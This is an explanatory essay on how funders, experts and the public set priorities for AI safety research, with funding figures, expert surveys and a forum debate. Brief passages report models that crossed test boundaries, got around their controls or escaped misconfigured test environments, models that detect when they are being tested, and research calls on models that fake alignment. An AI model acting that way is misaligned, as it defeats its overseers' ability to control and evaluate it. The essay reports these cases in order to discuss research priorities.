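# Democratic agenda-setting for AI safety research

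## What has to be decided when AI risks compete for research

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Its agenda is the way money, people and equipment are divided among the possible lines of research, whether or not anyone has written it down. Some questions have laboratories and paid researchers working on them, while others have only been discussed in a few blog posts. Democratic agenda-setting is the idea that the wider public should have a say in how these resources are divided, alongside the people who fund the research and the people who do it.

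AI risks are hard to prioritize for research by any method, because they differ so much in kind. Some are harms whose victims can already be counted, while others have never happened and may never happen, but would be very bad if they did.

### The candidates for study

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of risk, which earlier researchers had condensed from more than 1,700 entries in 74 frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the science, uses broader headings: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as disruption to labour markets. Six groups are enough to show which kinds of risk compete with each other for research.

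Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Nobody has seen a lasting case, but smaller episodes point in that direction. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, each published accounts of models that had crossed the boundaries of a test and affected real systems. The World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, writes in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* that OpenAI's model got around the controls on it. Anthropic's models got out through test environments that the company had misconfigured.

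Misuse is deliberate harm that people do with the help of AI. Researchers worry most about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In April 2026, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists, issued a statement warning that attackers need less expertise because models are getting better at tasks such as pathogen design.

Overreliance and mental harm are the risks that people will lean on AI until their own skills or judgment weaken, or come to depend on a chatbot in ways that hurt them. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that deskilling and addiction are overlooked AI risks. Some of the best evidence comes from a 2025 experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students. Students who had an AI tutor that could give them the answers did better in practice sessions, but once they lost access to it, they scored about 17% lower in exams than students who had never used AI.

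A system discriminates when it treats some groups of people worse than others. For example, researchers documented in 2019 that a health algorithm referred too few Black patients for care. Part of the dispute in 2026 is whether such harm counts as a safety problem. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences and found that 8 of the 2,182 papers on safety mentioned race. That number is low partly because each paper could go into only one class and the definition of "ethics" already included discrimination. But of 254 papers focused on race, across all classes, 3 described racial harm in the language of safety, which the sorting rule explains less easily.

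Job loss is easy to understand, but its causes need explaining. The Bank of Korea reported in August 2026 that employment among people aged 15 to 29 had fallen by 285,000 over four years, and that 268,000 of those jobs were in industries with high exposure to AI. Employment among people in their fifties rose in the same industries. The bank could not separate the effect of AI from other changes in hiring.

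Concentration of power is the risk that a few companies, governments or individuals use AI to gather wealth and control that nobody else can check. The 2026 evidence on this risk is expert opinion. The panel that Saeri and colleagues assembled estimated, on average, an 18% chance that it would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if no new precautions were taken. A catastrophe meant, roughly, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to institutions on a comparable scale.

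### Why some of it goes unstudied

Funding for AI safety has grown very fast. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, reported commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by the small grant-making platform Manifund, covers thirteen funders. Its estimates add up to about $1.85 billion for 2026, up from about $570 million in 2025. Many of the entries are best guesses, some money is counted twice because funders give to one another, and the total excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

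Funders' experience suggests that a field still has to choose what to fund even when its budget triples in a year. Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down many proposals, including good ones, and names its own staff time as the main bottleneck. A much smaller new scheme, grantmaking.ai, had $1 million to give away in the summer of 2026 and funded 33 of the 581 applications it received.

People are scarcer than money. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, up from 400 in 2022. Of these, 600 do technical work and 500 do policy, advocacy and similar work. The estimate is rough, because the author listed organisations and guessed their headcounts from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. One commenter pointed out that revisions to the historical figures had always been upward, and suggested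 that the technical count might be 50 to 100% too low. Doubling the technical count would still leave fewer than 2,000 people in 2025 to cover topics from bioweapons to labour markets.

People disagree about whether attention to one AI risk comes at the expense of another, as *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) notes in its study of the dispute between researchers who work on present social harms and those who work on uncontrollable AI. Attention to one risk may not always take from another, because alarm about one can attract donors who would otherwise have given nothing, and a single technique, such as better monitoring of what models do, may help against several. But researchers' time is limited, and someone who spends 2027 on pathogen screening cannot spend that year on chatbot dependence.

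The definition of AI safety also excludes some risks before anyone compares proposals. By Silva's definition, safety made up 6.4% of the papers accepted in 2025, or about 1,300. *Brainrot* counts more than 2,000 safety papers for the same year, from a narrower set of conferences. The counts probably differ because they define safety differently. A grant programme has to choose a definition too, and if it leaves out discrimination, research on discrimination won't be considered, however carefully the programme ranks proposals.

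### How bad, how likely, and how much research would help

Suppose a foundation has $10 million left and two proposals on its desk, each about a different risk. It needs to know how bad each outcome would be, how likely it is, and how much the research would reduce it. A crude way to combine the answers is to multiply them:

value of the research = badness of the outcome × its probability × the share of that probability the research would remove

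In an invented example, risk A has a 20% chance of happening, and the project on it would remove a hundredth of that chance. Risk B has a 5% chance, and its project would remove a tenth. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the project on B is worth two and a half times as much (0.005 against 0.002), although B is the less likely risk. If A's outcome is ten times worse, the project on A is worth four times as much. Two people who agree on every probability can therefore still fund different projects because they disagree about how bad each outcome would be.

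How bad an outcome would be is a question of values, and researchers who survey experts have to answer it before they begin, usually in the details of their definitions. Saeri and colleagues put a million deaths and $100 billion in losses at the same level of their scale, which works out at $100,000 per life. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), a poll on priorities for technical research, defined severe harm as the loss of more than 100 lives or more than $10 billion, which is $100 million per life. Both teams needed thresholds, and neither meant to put a price on a life, but the implied values differ by a factor of a thousand, and no experiment could show which is right. Saeri and colleagues concede that the levels may not match. They give the example of authoritarian lock-in, a dictatorship that nobody can remove, which might belong with 100 million deaths instead of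 one million.

How bad a risk is also depends on who bears the harm, not just on the total. Bristow and colleagues describe one camp as mainly utilitarian, concerned with the greatest number of people, including future generations, and the other as giving priority to those who already carry most of society's burdens. Someone in the second camp could accept a high estimate for loss of control and still want more of the money to go to research on discrimination.

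Researchers have no special authority over such judgments. The people who would live with the outcomes have a better claim to make them. In the Delphi study (a survey in which participants see one another's reasons and then revise their ratings), experts judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to nearly every risk on the list. But the public may not be ready to make these judgments, since most people have never had reason to think about what authoritarian lock-in, for example, would involve.

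The likelihood of an outcome, by contrast, is a question of fact, and specialists have the stronger claim to answer it. Their evidence varies greatly from one risk to the next. There are at least records of fraud and fake content. A monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, logged about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more in the first eight months of 2026 than in all of 2025. The monitor draws on press reports, so its counts partly reflect what journalists notice. There is no such record for a lasting loss of control. Saeri and colleagues rightly describe their panel's probabilities as summaries of expert belief, which are different from measured frequencies.

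People tend to forget to forecast how much research would help. Research on a terrible and likely outcome may be a poor use of a grant if nobody has a promising idea, or if the remedy is known and only enforcement is missing. O'Brien and colleagues are among the few who have asked about this directly. They had 53 experts rate areas from a list of 105 for importance and tractability, each on a scale from 1 to 5. They defined importance as whether solving the area's core problems would significantly cut the risk of severe harm, and tractability as whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress.

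Scores for importance and tractability often differed. Access control and interface hardening, which restrict who and what can reach a model, scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. The top-ranked area, forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow, scored 5.00 and 4.25. Each average comes from only three or four people, so the order of the list is not very reliable. The gap between importance and tractability is the more useful finding, and it appeared mostly in security engineering, where $10 million buys relatively little.

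Researchers and experienced grant-makers are the natural people to ask for this forecast, but they may favour their own specialities. O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether their respondents had done so, because the survey was anonymous. Research can also backfire, and one respondent feared that work on forecasting new abilities would help developers build them. The survey deliberately left out governance and social research, so a foundation cannot use it to judge whether a study of job loss would do more good than one of access control.

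A single ranking obscures these distinctions. When Saeri and colleagues asked every expert to pick the three risks that worried them most, overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth of 24, but it ranked twentieth by rated severity. They suggest that experts may overweight conspicuous risks outside their own field, or may care about something the severity scale doesn't capture. The first would be a factual mistake that better information could correct. The second would be a difference in values, and a funder who treated it as an error would be overruling experts who may well be right.

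### Studying a risk, regulating it, and shaping a model

Choosing what to study is easy to confuse with regulating AI or deciding how a model should behave. A project that follows a thousand teenagers for two years to see whether they grow dependent on chatbots is research. A law that bars companion chatbots for children is regulation. A developer's decision that its model should encourage a lonely user to call a friend is a choice about model behaviour. Someone can support the study while opposing the law, or want the law now and see the study as a way of delaying it.

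Priorities for regulation and research can also differ. The World Internet Conference ranks situations by urgency and potential consequences, on the grounds that governance resources and public attention are limited, and matches each to a response, such as rapid containment or long-term monitoring. This is a sensible way to direct regulators, but it leaves out whether new knowledge would help, and a research agenda would need that criterion too. Fraud with cloned voices, for example, may call for urgent action by platforms and police but rather little new science.

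The decisions affect one another. AI companies' safety frameworks state which dangerous abilities a model must show before the company adds safeguards. Silva argues that these frameworks determine which tests get built, and that the tests influence what researchers can get funded and published. Most of the frameworks don't include discrimination as a trigger for safeguards. If Silva is right, a company's rules for its own models also influence research outside the company.

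Agenda-setting procedures differ in who judges how bad each risk is, how likely it is, and how promising research on it is. In funder-driven agenda-setting, foundations, governments or AI companies set the priorities by deciding what to pay for. In expert-driven agenda-setting, researchers set them through the problems they choose to work on and through surveys and consensus reports. In public agenda-setting, people without professional expertise in the risks learn about them and then help choose the priorities. The philosopher Philip Kitcher developed this approach into an ideal called well-ordered science.

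## How funders set the agenda

Funders shape research through a series of fairly ordinary decisions. They pick a cause, write a call for proposals that lists eligible topics, appoint people to judge the applications, and make grants. The grants pay salaries, and the people who earn them train students and apply for the next round. If the call omits a topic, that topic loses researchers at every later step, even though nobody may have decided against it.

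### A foundation: Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, accounts for more than half of the money that Manifund expects AI safety funders to give in 2026. Most of its funding comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune comes from Facebook and who give through the foundation Good Ventures. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, wrote in an annual letter that the organisation directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from other donors, which leaves roughly four-fifths from Tuna and Moskovitz.

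According to Manifund, Open Philanthropy usually finds its grants through its own research rather than through applications, so its grants depend heavily on what its staff think to look for. When it does invite applications, it specifies the work it wants. In early 2025, its *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas. It favoured eight of them, including experiments on whether models fake good behaviour during training. It set a high bar for three others, including conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and applicants with a choice of topics were better off avoiding those. Nearly all 21 areas concern models that might deceive people, resist control or pursue goals that nobody gave them. The list does not include discrimination, job loss or dependence on chatbots.

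Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and the foundation aimed to reply within two weeks. It then invited the stronger applicants to send a research plan and a budget. For small grants, these and a short video call were usually enough. Grants ran from $50,000 to $5 million. Some of the money was for new professors setting up their first laboratories, and this kind of funding can determine what a university department works on for decades.

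Open Philanthropy admitted that the list leaned towards areas its evaluators already knew, and that it was not meant as a ranking of what matters most. This approach is reasonable, because evaluators who don't know a field can't tell a strong proposal from a weak one. But a field that nobody on the staff specialises in gets no section in the call, attracts few applicants, and gives the staff little reason to learn about it. Quite junior people can also do the drafting. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, describes its fellows' work on the foundation's technical team in *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. A fellow might write a section of a future call, under a mentor's guidance, after reading the literature and consulting outside experts.

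Other calls cover some of what this one left out. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals: AI Governance*, which closed in January 2026, was for projects that reduce catastrophic risks. Another of the foundation's calls, which Arizona State University shared with its researchers in *Funding Opportunity* (2026), offered $10–30 million for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. So the foundation cares about more than loss of control, though $30 million is small compared with the $1 billion it expects to commit to AI safety in the same year.

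Coefficient Giving now approves grants much faster. It reported in 2026 that a typical grant needs active approval from just one person besides the grant-maker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research (making AI systems do what people intend). Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control untrustworthy models, was expected to receive more than $70 million over two years.

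Funders with this much money create jobs and then recruit people to fill them. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for larger budgets and higher salaries, and it thinks many people now working at AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects. In September 2026 it opened *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders that uses talent scouts and pays a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder.

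A funder can also close a topic down. On 7 February 2026, Coefficient Giving stopped taking applications for its *Request for Proposals: AI for Forecasting and Sound Reasoning*. On 25 February, it added a notice to the request saying that it was winding down its whole Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects than it had announced. The decision may have been right, but people who had spent weeks on a proposal, or planned a career around the subject, had no part in it.

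### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Fellows on the technical team also write assessments of possible projects under three headings: importance, neglectedness and tractability. The method comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Effective altruists often write it as a product:

good done per extra dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness

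Importance is the good that would come from solving 1% of the problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that people would solve if resources grew by 1%. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar would increase those resources. Multiplying the three gives the good done per extra dollar. Importance covers how bad and how likely an outcome is, and the other two terms together estimate how much of the problem an extra grant would solve.

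Suppose a $10 million grant could go to a field that already has $20 million or to one that has $500 million. It would increase the first budget by 50% and the second by 2%. If every 1% of extra resources solves 0.1% of either problem, the grant would solve 5% of the small field's problem or 0.2% of the large one's. The small field is the better choice unless the large field's problem is more than 25 times as important. The numbers are invented, but this kind of reasoning often leads funders to support work that few others support.

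In the formula, importance depends heavily on a value judgment about whose lives count. Cremer and Kemp, in a paper discussed below, cite a low estimate that 10^16 people (ten million billion) could still be born on Earth. If all of them count equally, a project that cuts the chance of human extinction by one in a million saves ten billion lives in expectation, more than everyone now alive. If only the present population of about eight billion counts, the same project saves about 8,000. The two results differ by a factor of more than a million even though the evidence is the same.

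Judging neglectedness also involves a choice, because someone has to define the problem's scope. Courts, unions and civil rights groups already spend a great deal on addressing discrimination, so discrimination as a whole isn't neglected. Far fewer people work on racial bias in the language models that sort job applications. Judging tractability is closer to plain forecasting, but it depends on the deadline. Coefficient Giving has a team that works only on what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years, and a study that needs ten years of data will look useless to that team.

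This doesn't make the method bad, because a funder who refused to ask these questions would still be making value judgments, only less carefully. But at a private foundation, the people who make those judgments are accountable to the donors.

### A government programme: the Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched a fund for alignment research in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. The fund had reached £27 million by the time the institute published *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026). It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute checked each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full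 proposals, and 60 received money.

About 700 applications therefore failed before the expert reviewers saw a full proposal, and only about 40 failed afterwards. The most important selection came even earlier, when the fund's scope was set. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* limits the fund to two problems, how to stop AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Within those limits, the institute funded economists and physicists as well as computer scientists, but it would have rejected even an excellent study of AI and youth unemployment as irrelevant.

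Public programmes can be as changeable as private ones. When the UK AI Security Institute announced the grants, it promised another round for summer 2026. In a later notice in *The Alignment Project*, it said that a similar programme was unlikely that year, although other academic grants should follow.

Ministers decide how much the institute has to spend. In October 2026, HM Treasury promised it another £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The same package included £165 million for biosecurity and £10 million a year for work on how AI will change jobs. These amounts are hard to compare directly because not all of the money is for research and the sums don't all cover the same period. But they reflect a political choice about which AI risks deserve public money, and voters can at least find out who made that choice.

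### Research that AI companies pay for

Managers at AI companies assign researchers and computing power to problems, usually without a call for proposals, and can reassign them a month later. Company researchers have a great advantage in being able to study models before release, but their employer has an interest in what they find and in how soon the model ships.

Companies also pay for outside research, often with conditions that suit them. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (August 2026) offered up to $50,000 per project for safety work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The company had just released two such models, and it pays in credits for its own product, Tinker. The grants' list of topics is deliberately open-ended and includes good questions, such as whether training can improve a model's defensive hacking skills more than its offensive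 ones. But researchers can't use Tinker credits to pay an interviewer or survey teenagers.

Pooled funds partly separate companies from the choice of projects. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with philanthropic partners in late 2023. It has just over $10 million, and Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the fund chose its latest projects from more than 100 proposals. Britain's Alignment Project has an even wider mix of funders. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million, about a fifth, and Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic are also backers. There is no sign that OpenAI's money changed the topics, since the programme had already launched when the company joined. Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory relies more on companies. It will get £100 million from taxpayers and up to £200 million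 in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Company wealth is also turning into private philanthropy. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, and Manifund's rough estimate for 2026 is $250 million. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the team responsible for this funding. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, though much of that may go to causes other than AI safety. Stan wrote in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (September 2026) that the next wave of safety money depended on AI companies' stock market listings, and Anthropic has since listed.

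In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that older donors such as Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in technology companies, also have much of their wealth in AI. If so, the people who fund AI safety research tend to get richer when AI companies do well. They may still fund research the companies dislike. Tallinn's stated priorities, for example, include speed limits on AI, veto committees and off-switches.

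### Cremer and Kemp's case for democracy

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford and Luke Kemp of Cambridge criticised this concentration of influence well before the sums grew so large. They were writing about existential risk studies, the study of human extinction and comparable catastrophes, and in a footnote they traced much of the field's money to a few technology billionaires. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy alone had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI.

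Cremer and Kemp mainly criticized what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three beliefs. Transhumanists see value in moving beyond present human biology. Total utilitarians want the greatest total wellbeing for everyone who will ever live. Strong longtermists believe that, in at least some situations, people ought to choose whatever is best for the far future. Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold all three beliefs. They cite a survey in which less than a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, a broader group that includes utilitarians.

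These values get into research through definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risk so broadly that it includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp point out that this definition puts a nuclear war that kills everyone in the same category as a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology. Many people would find that bizarre, and a researcher who borrows the definition may never notice the value judgment in it.

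They give three main reasons for bringing in the public. The most basic is that everyone shares the future in question, so a small and unusual group has no right to define its dangers alone. They also expect a diverse group to judge better than a uniform one, partly because of a theorem about diversity and ability. *It's been a rough few months, hasn't it?*, a follow-up critique from January 2023, similarly calls effective altruism as a whole too homogeneous and hierarchical to notice its own blind spots. Finally, they fear extreme measures. People who believe that trillions of future lives are at stake can convince themselves that almost anything is justified, such as constant surveillance of everyone. A body that includes the people who would be watched is more likely to refuse.

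Cremer and Kemp concede that an unrepresentative view may still be correct, but argue that relying on one alone is risky when nobody knows which moral theory is right. This worry is reasonable, but it has less force against AI safety funding today than it had in 2021. Coefficient Giving now justifies its hurry mainly by the possibility that transformative AI will arrive within a few years, a reason that someone who cares only about people already alive can accept. The worry still applies to the choice among AI risks, where a funder who counts future people will give far more weight to extinction than to discrimination.

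### The argument on the forum

Cremer announced the paper in an Effective Altruism Forum post called *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, which went further than the paper. The paper's abstract calls for more democratic policy recommendations, but in the post Cremer demanded that effective altruism break up its big funding bodies and allow "bottom-up control over how funding is distributed". Cremer also wrote that some senior scholars had tried to stop publication because they feared offending donors, but admitted not knowing whether the fear was justified.

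Several grant-makers replied in the thread. Nick promised not to hold such criticism against anyone when making funding decisions, and another commenter said the same for Open Philanthropy. Will offered to pay for more criticism. These replies were generous, but they can't entirely solve the problem, because rejected applicants rarely learn the real reason and people who depend on one large donor may keep quiet whatever the donor says. Another commenter, Guy, wanted funders to stop making grants conditional on agreement with their views. Someone objected that an animal rights charity should be free to prefer applicants who care about animals. Guy agreed that this was legal and moral, but doubted that research done only by believers would be as good at finding the truth.

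The sharpest critic of the democratic proposals had written a doctoral thesis on democratic theory. The critic pointed out that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research, is also full of highly educated Westerners, and asked whether a citizens' assembly should replace it. Cremer answered that the paper never proposed replacing experts, and that countries with climate assemblies still use the IPCC.

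The critic then predicted that if an assembly representing the whole world controlled the money now going to long-term causes, funding for work on AI safety, engineered pandemics and nuclear war would fall dramatically. The critic described the typical world citizen as strongly religious and nationalist, and said such a person would be hard to persuade of longtermism. The critic also argued that undemocratic institutions sometimes do better when voters are systematically biased, and gave independent central banks as an example.

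A commenter called David defended the paper against some of these attacks but objected that democratic funding would make "hits-based giving" impossible. This is the practice of backing many projects that will probably fail for the sake of the few that succeed enormously. If most members of a committee expect a project to fail, they may well vote it down, even when the small chance of success is worth the money. David also argued that democratic funding would struggle to find neglected causes, since a cause that most people already cared about would probably not be neglected.

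This is a strong argument against letting the public vote on individual grants, but a weaker one against letting it set broad priorities. An assembly could decide how to divide a budget among research on loss of control, misuse and discrimination, and reserve a fifth for long shots. Specialists would then choose the projects. Assembly members could also learn about a neglected cause before voting, which ordinary voters seldom do.

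Another commenter, James, suggested that Open Philanthropy find out by commissioning an assembly to allocate its existential-risk money, with Open Philanthropy's researchers supplying the evidence, and seeing how far the result differed from the staff's choices. James wrote that if the researchers could not convince a random group of people, it would be worth asking whether the fault lay with the people, the explanation or the reasoning. The critic liked the idea of a global assembly but did not want to spend Open Philanthropy's money on it, because the money could do so much good elsewhere. The critic added that an assembly with a longtermist purpose fixed in advance would not be very democratic.

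James gave three answers. First, every assembly needs a question to start from. Second, a person's religion or attitude to gay people has no obvious bearing on whether they fear pandemics more than nuclear war. Third, judging an assembly by how closely it matches the present budget assumes that the present budget is right, which is the point in dispute. The third answer is the strongest, but by the same reasoning, a different budget wouldn't show that the assembly had chosen better. Neither side had much evidence about what an assembly would do. A trial need not be expensive. A $5 million trial would use 0.5% of Coefficient Giving's spending at its 2026 level, and an assembly could draw up an imaginary budget for much less.

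Other commenters questioned whether fair representation was the right goal. One argued that people who care unusually much about extinction may reasonably dominate a small field devoted to it, just as other people dominate other fields. Someone replied that this argument fails when the field's recommendations, such as global surveillance, would affect everybody. The first commenter answered that governments consult many groups before adopting anything so large, and added that an assembly of living people leaves out future generations, who may have more at stake than anyone.

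### Whose money it is

Most people would not think that a private donor owes the public a say over a small gift. Someone who gives $1,000 to a cat shelter doesn't need to ask the neighbours whether another cause deserves it more. Even for large donations, giving the public a say is difficult in practice. One forum commenter objected to Cremer that only the donors can break up their own foundation, and that few people will hand their money to others who want to use it for different ends. Some donors may not give if it means losing control of the money.

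But Tuna and Moskovitz differ from the friend of cats because they supply most of Coefficient Giving's money, the foundation accounts for more than half of the tracked funding in its field, and the research concerns dangers to people who never asked for their help. A researcher whom Coefficient Giving turns down can apply elsewhere, but the alternatives overlap. Lightcone Commons, a new platform, lets donors share the cost of grants and defer to evaluators while keeping full control of their money. Manifund lists Moskovitz and Tallinn among its first backers. A donor this dominant probably doesn't owe the public a vote on each grant, but it probably does owe them published reasons, freedom to disagree openly without penalty, and a serious attempt to learn what informed members of the public would choose. The duty would shrink if other large funders with different values entered the field.

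The public has a much stronger claim on tax money because it provided that money. Ministers can reply that voters elected them to make such choices, which is a better answer than any foundation can give. But an election gives only weak consent, because voters cannot reject a government's alignment budget while supporting its economic policy, and most will never hear of the two questions that determine which projects the Alignment Project considers. There is a good case for asking the public directly, as some research programmes in other fields have done.

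Company money raises a conflict of interest as well as a question of ownership. A company that creates a risk has a duty to study it, much as a drug company has to test its drugs, and it would be odd to excuse the company because the public had not approved the experiments. But the duty to pay for research doesn't give the company a right to choose the questions. It has an obvious reason to prefer research that would make its product more attractive over research that might delay the product's release. The company could pay into a fund and let others choose the topics, which is partly how the Alignment Project works. That isn't possible for research that only company staff can do, on models that nobody outside has seen, so the public would have to rely on regulators or on the company's willingness to listen.

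## How experts set the agenda

Even funders with firm views ask researchers which projects are worth paying for. Some scientists have argued that researchers should also choose the problems, without direction from funders, governments or the public.

### Polanyi's case for leaving scientists alone

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, in *The Republic of Science* (1962), compared science to a jigsaw puzzle that a group of helpers has to finish as fast as possible. If each helper takes a share of the pieces and works alone, few of those pieces will fit together. The helpers do much better around one table, where each can see what the others have added and look for a piece that now fits. Nobody has to know in advance what the picture shows. If a supervisor dictated every move, the group would achieve no more than the supervisor could alone.

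Polanyi called this the mutual adjustment of independent initiatives, and thought science works the same way. Scientists read one another's results and choose their next problem in response, much as buyers and sellers respond to prices. Each looks for a problem that is neither too easy nor too hard. They judge the work by its plausibility, originality and scientific value, but not by its usefulness to the public. Scientific value depends on the work's accuracy, its importance to the rest of science and how interesting its subject is.

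No scientist understands more than a small part of science, so it isn't obvious how scientists could share standards or tell a funder where money should go. Polanyi answered that neighbouring specialities overlap. An astronomer can't judge medicine but can judge some physics, a physicist can judge some chemistry, and a chain of such judgments connects the whole of science. He argued that funders should follow the resulting opinion and move money from fields that are no longer productive to fields that are producing distinguished work.

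Polanyi called the aim of steering science towards public welfare "impossible and indeed nonsensical", because nobody can predict where discoveries will lead. On a BBC radio programme in January 1945, neither Polanyi nor the philosopher Bertrand Russell could think of a technical use for Einstein's theory of relativity. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Polanyi also described an attempt to coordinate research at British universities after the war. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, asked committees of scientists to list neglected subjects. Polanyi helped to compile the list for chemistry, found it vague and trivial, and thought the exercise had almost no effect on the universities.

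The relativity story is good evidence against making physicists justify basic research by its uses. It is less relevant to AI safety research, which exists to prevent particular harms. Polanyi accepted that scientists may turn to tasks of public interest in an emergency, and he excluded from his argument the work of industrial and government laboratories, where much AI safety research happens. The Royal Society drew up a poor list, but another group of scientists might draw up a better one.

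Mutual adjustment describes part of how AI safety researchers work. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) give an example in the second edition of the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities. Evaluators found that some models can detect when they are being tested, and other researchers are now looking for ways to remove the clues that reveal a test. Researchers can respond to a finding like this without waiting for a committee to assign them the problem.

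### What incentives leave open

Philip Kitcher agrees that independent researchers can divide up a shared problem well. In *Organizing Inquiry*, a chapter of the 2001 book *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, he describes how the family dog got out through an open gate two or three hours before the local coyotes became active. Four people could search, and the dog had probably taken one of two routes. Even if one route was more likely, it would have been a mistake for all four to search it, so they split up, and they found the dog.

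Scientists are rarely as unselfish as a family looking for its dog, but Kitcher thinks selfish motives can produce a similar result. Suppose 100 chemists all want the prize for working out the structure of an important molecule. In this invented example, one method has an 80% chance of working and another has a 40% chance. The methods succeed or fail independently, and the number of people using a method doesn't change its chance of working. If both work, each is equally likely to give the answer first. If everyone uses the better method, each chemist has a 0.8% chance of the prize. Anyone who switches to the other method faces less competition, so people will keep switching until the odds are about equal, with roughly 73 chemists on the better method and 27 on the other. Each chemist then has about a 0.88% chance of the prize, and the chance that somebody solves the problem has risen from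 80% to 88%.

The example works because all the chemists want to solve the same problem. The prize spreads them across methods, but it can't show whether the molecule was worth studying. Kitcher doubts that anyone could design incentives for science as a whole in this way, because people's ideas of which truths are significant depend on their circumstances and change as they learn. A community also has values besides knowledge, and research can conflict with them. The desire for acclaim can even do harm by tempting researchers to leap to conclusions that suit popular prejudices.

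In AI safety, a prize might lead researchers to divide sensibly between two ways of detecting deception in a model, but it would not show whether deception deserves more researchers than discrimination.

*Toward More Inclusive Science* (2025), a chapter on public participation in research, separates problems that arise inside a science from problems that society brings to it. Finding the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists had predicted, was the first kind of problem, and clean energy is the second. Scientists are the best judges of the first kind, but their training gives them no special insight into which social problems are most pressing. They may also turn away from such problems to advance their careers, because journals and prize committees reward work that other specialists admire. Social scientists can find out what people need, but they have little say in setting large research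 priorities.

### How the Singapore Consensus was made

Experts can also set the agenda deliberately. Singapore's government convened the Singapore Consensus, one of the largest attempts by AI safety researchers to agree on priorities. More than 100 people attended each of its first two conferences, from 11 countries on 26 April 2025 and from 13 countries on 18 and 19 May 2026. Most of the 2026 secretariat came from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. The rest came from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks.

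A planning committee of eight drafted the first edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) from the *International AI Safety Report* and about a dozen earlier research agendas, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. The committee sent the draft to everyone at the conference and revised it over several rounds in response to written comments and in-person discussion. The second edition began as an update of the first. All eight committee members returned, and six people joined them, including Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies.

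In describing the process, neither team explains how the organisers chose whom to invite or mentions a vote. A topic already in the draft would therefore probably stay unless somebody objected, while a missing topic needed a participant who cared enough to propose it. Both editions also exclude research on AI policy, so nobody could use the process to argue that a study of liability law would do more good than another test of models.

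The first edition had three areas. Risk assessment is the study of how severe and likely harms are, development covers ways to build systems that people can trust, and control covers monitoring and intervention once a system is in use. Work on society's ability to cope with AI was the last subsection under control. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues made it a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing numbers of incidents had convinced them that prevention alone was not enough. This area includes shared incident reporting, screening of synthetic DNA orders, and research on helping the public recognise scams and fake content.

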